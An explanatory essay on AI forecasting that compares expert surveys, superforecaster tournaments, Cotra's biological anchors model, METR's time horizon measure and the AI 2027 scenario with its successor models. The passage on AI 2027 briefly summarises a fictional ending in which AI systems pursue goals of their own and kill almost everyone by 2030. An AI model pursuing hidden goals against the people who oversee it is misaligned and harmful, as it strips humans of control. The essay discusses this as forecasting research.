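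Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, superforecasters $1,000, and members of the public $8 per survey. The institute also awards prizes for accuracy, using proper scoring rules. Prizes can distort forecasts if only the best scores win, because a panellist may gamble on an extreme answer. For questions that no public data can settle, the institute plans to ask the panel for its best estimate of the true value on the closing date. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,071,000 over two years to set up the panel.

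Panellists also explain their forecasts in writing, and people and language models judge the explanations for a separate prize. The first three surveys produced 1.7 million words. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, the median expert 44 and the median member of the public 29. The explanations can show that two people disagree about how to read the question rather than about AI. On the Millennium Prize question, some panellists gave low probabilities for 2027 because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award. Others considered only whether AI could do the mathematics, and cited a remark by the head of Google DeepMind that the company was close to solving one of the problems.

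The superforecasters and the public answer the same questions as the experts, which lets the institute check whether knowing about AI changes people's forecasts. The public expected less progress than the experts on most questions. For example, its median forecast for FrontierMath by 2030 was 50%, against the experts' 75%. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress, and according to Todd, they have been less accurate than the experts on the questions settled so far.

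### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group, runs much larger surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences and in a leading journal. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that the questions have barely changed since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, in which 352 of the 1,634 authors contacted replied (21%).

The newest survey took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026, more than 18 months later. LEAP released its second survey eight weeks after closing it. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the AI Impacts survey received 2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations, a response rate of 10%. After removing people invited by mistake, the researchers analysed 1,580 responses.

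AI Impacts asks about full automation in two ways and assigns the wordings at random. Some respondents estimate when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimate when "full automation of labour" will arrive, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. AI Impacts tells respondents to consider what is feasible, not what employers will adopt. Each person gives three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves to find the year by which the group gives a 50% chance of arrival.

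| Survey | Responses | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. The two groups were randomly assigned and should hold similar beliefs on average, so the gap must come mainly from the questions.

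Part of the gap may come from interpretation. Some researchers may read "task" as something small and well defined, and think of an occupation as also including judgement and responsibility. The preceding questions also differ. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 survey, explains that people who got the occupation wording first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job that would be among the last to be automated. This probably made them think about the hardest cases. The researchers who ran the latest survey don't know why the gap is so large.

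The blogger Zvi takes a harsher view in *AI Impacts Survey*. Zvi asks whether respondents really expect AI to outdo people at everything and then leave human jobs in place for generations, and concludes that they are choosing not to think about it very hard. That is plausible, because although these researchers know a great deal about AI, most rarely put dates on its distant future, and their reward for taking part didn't depend on accuracy. The training described in the previous section teaches people to make an estimate in several ways and compare the results. Anyone who did that here would notice the conflict and have to resolve it.

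The surveys can't show whether practice would close the gap, because AI Impacts did not ask trained forecasters the same two questions. The gap is also weak evidence about expert forecasts on questions like FrontierMath, where experts have a baseline, a deadline a few years away and a published score. But because of the gap, anyone who quotes 2042 as what AI researchers believe should add that 2098 comes from the same survey. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pools the two sets of answers from 2023, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Changes between surveys are easier to interpret than any single date, because the wording stays the same. In eight years the date for every task moved 19 years closer, and the date for every occupation moved 40 years closer.

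### Are AI experts biased?

People who expect AI to advance quickly may be more willing to answer a survey about it. This affected some early work. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, notes that 72 of the 170 respondents in a well-known earlier survey had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, and that this group was the most willing to reply. Only 29 of the 170 were among the 100 most-cited authors in AI. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and found that the choice of conference affected every forecast. Attendees of the meeting on human-level AI gave the earliest dates.

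The larger surveys have partly dealt with this problem. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. LEAP compared its participants with the people it had invited and found two large differences. About 28% of participants, compared with 14% of invitees, had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good. The institute defined such ties broadly enough to include anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. The other difference was that 8% of participants worked at a top AI laboratory, compared with 18% of invitees.

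LEAP corrects for this by giving more weight to under-represented groups and less to over-represented ones, so that someone with ties to effective altruism counts for about half as much as before. This hardly changed the main results, which suggests that imbalances in the traits the institute measured did not skew them much. But weighting can't correct for differences nobody recorded. If the economists who agreed to take part were more excited about AI than those who ignored the invitation, the results would still be skewed.

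Laboratory staff see new models first, but their forecasts are particularly hard to collect. Portfolio reports that the AI Impacts sample probably has too few of them, because leading companies now publish less at the conferences from which the sample is drawn. LEAP invites them directly, but several panellists skip questions they have inside information about.

Financial interest is another worry. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes *The Economist*'s suspicion that some of the grandest claims about AI are partly marketing. In a 2026 study, 52 AI specialists expected larger gains in productivity and economic growth than economists, superforecasters or the public did. Klement, in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, attributes this partly to "talking your own book", or promoting what you stand to profit from.

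LEAP's results suggest otherwise. Murphy and colleagues found only small and rarely statistically significant differences between industry staff, economists, computer scientists and policy specialists, and the median expert expected much slower progress than the heads of AI companies. However, only 20 of the industry panellists worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, too few to show much about how employees of those companies differ from other experts. People with a stake in AI can also be right, and Todd judges that over the past 18 months company leaders were only a little too optimistic, while most other people expected too little progress. That comparison relies on informal statements, and Todd had himself argued that AGI might arrive by 2030.

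Even people with nothing to sell may have chosen to work on AI because they admire it. PC Gamer's *'AI experts' disagree with the public about whether it's a good thing* mocks a 2024 survey for drawing its experts from people who had written for or spoken at AI conferences. In that survey, 73% of the experts thought AI would be good for jobs, against 23% of US adults. But expecting AI to advance quickly is different from welcoming it. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Fear could bias forecasts towards early dates as easily as enthusiasm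 could.

In mathematics, at least, AI researchers made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI progress. According to Todd, the median respondent to the December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a major open problem of the Millennium Prize kind in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in less than two years.

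## The case for models and scenarios built by researchers

Surveys such as LEAP collect short answers from hundreds of people. Other AI forecasts come from small groups of researchers who spend months or years on one problem, building a model or writing a detailed scenario. These researchers usually publish a predicted date too, but they tend to value it less than the reasoning behind it.

Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, said in the reply to Abramovitch that he had changed what he worked on because he preferred such projects to tournaments. He thinks many important questions about AI still need long chains of conceptual reasoning.

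In a podcast interview, episode 50 of AXRP (2026), Lifland gave an example of what the writers learned from working on the scenario. They wanted a hopeful ending in which the world had plenty of time to make advanced AI safe, but they couldn't write one that seemed realistic because the geopolitical assumptions it needed were too hard to believe. A tournament would be unlikely to produce that kind of insight, though the insight depends heavily on what a few writers found plausible.

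Lifland still helps run the yearly AI survey. It gives people a shared record of how fast AI is moving compared with what they expected, and it helps identify accurate forecasters. He doesn't expect the answers to guide important decisions directly, and he called the choice to run the 2026 edition borderline. It took only 18 hours of his own time and perhaps 20 to 60 hours of other people's. Ryan Greenblatt and Ajeya Cotra, who both study the future of AI, came second and third in the 2025 survey, but Lifland thinks people may read too much into a ranking based on so few questions.

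### Cotra's biological anchors model

In 2020 Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published a model of when developers would be able to afford enough computing power to train "transformative AI". She defined this as software with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution.

The model starts with the number of arithmetic operations that training would take. Nobody had trained such a system, so Cotra looked for comparisons in biology. If a human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it does about 10²⁴ in its first 30 years. Evolving that brain took far more, perhaps 10⁴¹ counting the activity of every nervous system along the way. Cotra gave most of the weight to estimates between these extremes, largely those for an artificial neural network that uses about as much computing power as a brain and needs a lot of data to train.

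Three other inputs determine what developers can afford: the price of computing, the largest sum anyone will spend on one training run, and algorithmic progress, which lets developers get the same result with fewer operations. Let R be the number of operations required with 2020 methods. In year t, let S be the largest budget, F the number of operations a dollar buys, and A the factor by which algorithms have improved since 2020. Then

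Probability that training is affordable in year t = probability that R ≤ S × F × A

| Input | What people can measure | What they have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Compute required | Very little, since even estimates for the brain vary widely | Which biological comparison applies |
| Price of compute | Past prices and speeds of chips | How long prices will keep falling |
| Spending | The cost of past training runs, often estimated | How much a company or state would ever pay |
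| Algorithmic progress | Past gains on a few benchmarks | Whether transformative AI would benefit as much |

Suppose training would take 10³⁰ operations, a dollar buys 10¹⁷, and the largest budget is $100 million. Developers can afford 10²⁵ operations and need 100,000 times as many, which is 16.6 doublings. If the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, budgets double every 2 years, and algorithms become twice as efficient every 2.5 years, the three trends give 1.3 doublings a year, and training becomes affordable after about 13 years. The table shows how the answer changes with other assumptions.

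| Assumption | 10³⁰ operations needed | 10³³ operations needed |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 13 years | 20 years |
| Budgets double only every 4 years | 16 years | 25 years |
| Algorithms double in efficiency every year | 9 years | 14 years |

Cotra treated her model's output as a rough guide to when transformative AI would arrive. She thought its probabilities were too high for the next few years, because data and testing might not be ready, and too low for the distant future, because someone might find a completely different route to it.

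The Forecasting Research Institute later ran Cotra's model with other people's inputs. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting catastrophic risks, and some of the questions matched Cotra's inputs on price, spending and algorithms. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports the model's results with the superforecasters' median answers and Cotra's original estimates of the compute required.

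| Chance that the compute is affordable by | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's inputs | 8% | 46% | 78% |
| Superforecasters' inputs | 3% | 20% | 61% |

Cotra's model gave a median date for transformative AI of about 2080 with the superforecasters' inputs, compared with 2050 in her original report. She moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. People who accept the same model and the same biological comparisons can therefore reach dates 30 years apart, because they have to judge how far each measured trend will continue.

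When asked directly in a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave a median 3.8% chance of transformative AI by 2070, while their inputs to Cotra's model implied about 35%. The survey used a stricter definition, which required world economic output to grow by more than 15% in a year, and Hadshar cautions that the model's output doesn't represent the forecasters' views. But the direct answers were also inconsistent with each other. The same group gave only a 3% chance of growth that fast by 2100, which should be at least as high as their figure for 2070. Splitting a question into parts and comparing the answers can expose contradictions like these, so a model is useful even to people who distrust its final number.

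Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra with predicting the current AI boom and introducing concepts such as time horizons, but says an AGI date around the 2050s is no longer plausible. If that is right, the superforecasters' inputs moved the model's date in the wrong direction.

### METR's time horizon

Cotra had to guess what AI could do with a given amount of computing power. METR's time horizon instead measures the length of tasks that existing models can complete.

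METR needed tasks easy enough for old models and hard enough for new ones, so it combined three sets of them, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. One set has 66 short steps from software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Another has research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, runs an AI model on all of them, and fits a curve to the model's success rate. If t is the human time and h is the time horizon at 50% success, the curve has the form

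Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and only 27 minutes at 80%. Those two figures imply a k of about 0.58, so the model should succeed on about 71% of one-hour tasks and 30% of 20-hour tasks. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are for people. An AI model may finish a five-hour task in minutes.

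Second Thoughts complains that many readers took METR's trend as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years, although the study contains little evidence about AGI. To convert a time horizon into a date for AGI, a forecaster has to decide which horizon would be long enough and how fast horizons will grow.

### From AI 2027 to the AI Futures Model

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain. Its AI systems come close to automating all coding in early 2027, then take over AI research, and within about a year they are much better than the best humans at every mental task. In one ending, the AIs have goals of their own and kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and its AIs turn out to be safe. The authors spent more than a year on the project, drafting one period at a time until they reached an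 ending, then scrapping the draft and starting again.

A story this detailed is bound to be wrong somewhere. Lifland told AXRP that the team chose what it thought most likely on the big questions, then committed to details it knew were improbable. For example, he recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the fictional AIs develop. Choosing the most likely event every month would also be misleading. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, a story written that way will never include it, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 52%.

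AI also advances faster in the scenario than its authors expected. When the project began, Kokotajlo, the lead author, had a median of 2027 for the intelligence explosion, the point at which AIs rapidly improve themselves. By publication his median had moved to 2028, and the other authors' medians were later still. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* therefore suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast" scenario, meaning there was roughly a one-in-five chance that AI would advance at least that quickly. The authors kept 2027 because changing it would have been annoying and because it was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year.

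They also published a model that extrapolated METR's time horizon to the point where AI could replace human coders. They did much of this work late in the project, and Lifland says it mainly explained their reasoning, since moving the story by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting.

In December 2025 the team replaced it with the AI Futures Model, which simulates how AI could automate coding, then learn to choose good research directions, and finally speed up its own improvement. The first milestone is the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Like Cotra's model, the AI Futures Model combines computing power and better algorithms into one quantity, "effective compute". The forecaster judges what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, and the model then estimates how much effective compute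 it takes to reach that horizon and when a company will have that much.

In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median estimates were that an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of one year, and that horizons were doubling every four months. The best horizon in April 2026 was 1.5 hours. If a working year is 2,000 hours, reaching a one-year horizon would take 10.4 more doublings, which at a steady pace would end in autumn 2029. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was earlier, in mid-2028, partly because the model allows growth to speed up. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the doublings would end in July 2028. The assumption about acceleration matters more than the choice of horizon, since requiring three years instead of one would add only six months at the steady pace, or two months if growth sped up this way.

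### How the predictions have held up

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compared the actual change in each quantity with the change it had predicted, and found that progress overall was running at about 65% of the predicted pace.

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
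| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over other US companies | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The authors got 65% by averaging the results by category, because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their 2025 model in which superhuman coding arrives in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the line on the authors' graph, which contained an error. The speedup that AI gives to AI research was also behind schedule, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of where it stood in early 2025. The whole scenario depends on that speedup, so a shortfall there matters more than a missed valuation.

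The authors also judged that most of the story's descriptions of AI in 2025 were on pace, though they admitted that one passage, about how companies train models to follow written rules, was already true when they published it. They were grading their own work, and descriptions are easier to grade generously than numbers.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. Part of the increase may come from dropping older predictions, including the one about SWE-bench Verified. They said their biggest error was their prediction about public attention to AI, and they found no sign that China had merged its AI projects as the story describes.

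Their forecasts have moved back and forth. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than the previous model had, largely because they expected less help from AI before that point. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was then late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. By April 2026 the medians had moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030, because time horizons had grown quickly and Kokotajlo was impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The August update moved them slightly earlier.

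Then in November METR estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a quantity the authors had become more cautious about a year before. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone accounted for a speedup of about 1.7 times. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), that was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of this at under 4%.

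The authors responded by keeping only the simulated futures in which the speedup had reached 1.7 by November 2026. In those futures, the median date for a "Superhuman AI Researcher" was February 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The date moved later when they also required that the speedup had been only 1.2 in May. This filtering relies heavily on the most extreme runs of a model whose forecast had just been badly wrong, and the authors could not firmly establish why. But their simpler extrapolations, which don't use the filtered runs, gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

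All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Lifland's median had been about 2030. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of one in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thinks many people should have shortened their timelines months before METR's report.

### Adjustable inputs and missing checks

A model with many inputs can produce almost any date. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and uses 8 in its own model. According to the paper, changing the single parameter for whether growth in time horizons speeds up could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

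The authors largely accept this criticism. In August they wrote that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses", and added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "coding uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. The uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's medians were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months and gives a date around May 2028.

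The starting figure for uplift is very uncertain. A METR experiment found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while a survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, raising the starting uplift from 1.2 to 4 moves the forecast from May 2029 to autumn 2027.

Kokotajlo became more confident because the three methods gave almost the same date. This agreement would be strong evidence if different people had chosen the inputs independently, but Kokotajlo made the judgements for all three methods, and lengthened the doubling time partly out of respect for the views of Lifland and Greenblatt. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs.

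Outsiders can check the parts of a model that its authors publish. A critic who writes as titotal examined the code behind the original AI 2027 timelines model and wrote a long critique. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* compares the project to war games about an invasion of Taiwan. Nobody expects a war game to predict a war precisely, but playing one helps armed forces prepare. The response also recommends plans that would still work if the project's forecasts turned out to be badly wrong. This is a good defence of writing scenarios, but it doesn't justify any particular date.

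Outsiders have much less information for judging the evidence that moved the dates in November. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important data from METR's report, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Cotra, who now works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

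Data from other companies suggests slower progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, uses figures from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks, where a computer must be able to mark each answer. The time horizon at 80% success for OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, the company that METR studied, so some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between companies.

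### What happens if the scenario is wrong

A vivid story reaches people who would never read a model, but they may remember little more than the year in its title. When the AI 2027 forecasters moved their dates later in November 2025, Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, called the scenario a work of fiction that had misled the government, and wrote that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry about it. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 ran *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* ("The end is coming later, AI will no longer destroy the world soon").

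Kokotajlo replied that the team's estimates had been later than 2027 at publication and were now a little later still. The authors added a note to the scenario's website saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were later. The note is accurate, but they could have prevented much of the confusion with a different title. Being wrong about 2027 would also count against them more now than it would have in 2025, because all of them now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive that year.

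Abramovitch expects the scenario to look like a false alarm and hurt the credibility of people who worry about AI safety, even if its events are given twice as long to happen. In the scenario, most of OpenBrain's human staff can no longer contribute usefully by June 2027. Lifland also worries about credibility, but guesses that many people would still give the authors some credit if this happened in 2030 instead. They also disagreed about the scenario's claim that robot factories and their infrastructure fill large parts of the ocean by early 2030. Abramovitch offered to bet that they would cover less than a fifth of the ocean by the end of 2032, and Lifland thought there was about a one in three chance that they would cover more.

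## Do good general forecasters forecast AI well?

Researchers have been testing general forecasters on AI questions since 2021, and enough of those questions have now resolved to give a partial answer.

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who teaches machine learning at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of the highest scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Between 60 and 70 generalists took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Steinhardt's research group had created one of the benchmarks, MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests. The table shows the results for the first deadline.

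| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Classifying images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU scores both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The size of the MATH error was partly bad luck. The record was about 7% until the results for Google's Minerva model came out on the day of the deadline. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecast would have been slightly too high.

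Steinhardt had not expected such fast progress either. He had been surprised that the forecasters expected MATH scores to pass 50% by 2025, and he believed that most machine-learning researchers expected even less progress than he did. He also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, for a forecast of MATH scores in 2026. Minerva's score in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

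A year later the specialists looked better. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) ranks the Metaculus community and Steinhardt about equal first, followed by the AI experts in the 2022 XPT, that tournament's superforecasters, and finally Hypermind. Lack of expertise can't explain the whole ranking, because anyone can forecast on Metaculus and many of its users are generalists.

Hypermind's forecasters made one mistake that technical knowledge would have prevented. At one point their median forecast for MMLU in June 2023 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining the methods behind two existing models would already give 74.2%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%. One participant partly blamed Hypermind's website, which had limited how wide a range people could enter. It also displayed the current score, which may have pulled less informed forecasts down.

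### The 2022 tournament

The XPT allows a fairer comparison, because superforecasters and experts answered the same questions over the same months. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a summary of the project, mistakenly gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.

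Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in groups of only superforecasters or only experts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for a second debate, after which everyone forecast alone again. People typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The institute rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy because it wanted to know whether people who disagreed could persuade each other. The last forecasts date from 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

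By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the outcome of each of four AI questions. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long texts. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school pupils, and AI systems reached its gold-medal standard in July 2025.

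| Actual outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further out on every question. How much further depends on the scoring rule. For the Olympiad,

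Squared error: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95 for superforecasters, (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84 for experts

Log score: ln(0.023) ≈ −3.8 for superforecasters, ln(0.086) ≈ −2.5 for experts

The squared errors are fairly close because both are near the maximum of 1. The log scores are further apart because the gap between them depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, and the experts thought a gold medal 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters did. As with Ana and Ben, one event can't show which probability was more reasonable. Over many such questions, the superforecasters' probability would score better under either rule if fewer than about 5% of the events happened.

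The experts gave the actual outcomes 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times the probabilities that the superforecasters did. Much the same improvement in language models raised all four results, so anyone who underestimated it would have been wrong four times. If the four results amount to one surprise, the evidence favours the experts by a factor of only about 3. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better, but this assumes that the questions were independent.

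The Olympiad question also had the same bias as the Metaculus question about the Moon. It could resolve by 2025 only if the gold medal came early, so cautious forecasts could not yet be proved right.

### Results across all subjects

The superforecasters and the experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate on the 38 resolved questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at roughly the 3rd percentile.

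The superforecasters were less accurate than the experts on AI, but they partly offset this by being more accurate on climate technology. Both groups expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to get much cheaper by 2024. The median superforecaster predicted $4.50 a kilogram and the median expert $3.50, while the actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year, and experts predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

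In both fields, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The AI experts may have known something the superforecasters didn't. It is also possible that specialists in any technology tend to be optimistic about it, and that AI happened to be the field where optimism was right.

Individual forecasters in either group failed to beat two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. These methods did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, though a forecast of no change would have been far off for MATH. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change method, but not that it beat the trend method. Combining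 forecasts therefore mattered more than choosing between superforecasters and experts.

The institute also hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run views to trust. It divided participants into four groups by their scores on the resolved questions and compared the groups' views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these views were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter was no more or less worried than the rest, so the results gave no reason to prefer either side's view of AI's long-run danger.

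### What LEAP's panel got wrong

When LEAP started in 2025, everyone on its panel had already seen several years of rapid AI progress. The table compares the median expert's forecasts with what has happened since. The superforecasters mostly shared those forecasts.

| Question | Median expert | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 31% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | 55% | 87% by June 2026, on a revised version |
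| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75% | As above |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2030 | 33% | Already matched |
| AI solves or helps solve a Millennium Prize problem by end of 2027 | 10% chance | Two solved in 2026, resolution uncertain |

The first FrontierMath deadline gives the cleanest result because it came before Epoch AI revised the benchmark. The forecasts were too low but reasonable. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert's three numbers were 23.3%, 31% and 41.3%, so the actual score fell just inside the top of that range. Under LEAP's scoring rule, those numbers receive a penalty of 9.35. The public's medians of 20%, 27% and 35% receive 16.3, and a forecast of no change, with the 19% baseline entered for all three numbers, would receive 32.6.

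About half a year earlier, respondents to the 2025 AI survey that Lifland helped run gave a median forecast of 40% for the same date, according to Epoch AI. A model had already scored 24% by the end of that survey, so part of LEAP's error may come from showing panellists a lower starting point.

The forecasts for later years look much worse. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's model reached 87% in June 2026. The median expert had given only a 25% chance of a score above 70% by the end of 2027. These forecasts have not formally been proved wrong, because LEAP's question refers to the original version of the benchmark.

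One panellist explained their forecast by noting that scores on MATH had risen from 7% in 2021 to 72% in 2023 and 90% in 2024, and suggested that FrontierMath could reach 70% or 80% by 2028. Others argued that the fastest progress was over, that there was too little good mathematical text to train on, or that companies would lose interest in the benchmark. A mathematician on the panel doubted that language models would ever excel at complex mathematics.

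**Coding.** LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) is a set of difficult programming problems that changes over time. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports panellists' forecasts from 20 November to 20 December 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33% on one calendar quarter's problems, the score the median expert had forecast for five years later. 25% of superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

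The jump was smaller than it sounds. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so each was worth nearly seven percentage points. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, covering three different problems in total, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that could typically solve 20% of such problems would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in six. But the question was about the highest score by any model, so lucky results count, and forecasters should have allowed for them.

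**Mathematics.** The median expert on LEAP's panel, who gave 10% for 2027, gave AI a 20% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by the end of 2030 and a 60% chance by the end of 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. The experts disagreed widely. For 2030, a quarter of them gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations for fluid motion can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the agents took 88 hours and that another AI model took 17 more to put the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The agents built on a strategy that two Spanish mathematicians had developed without AI.

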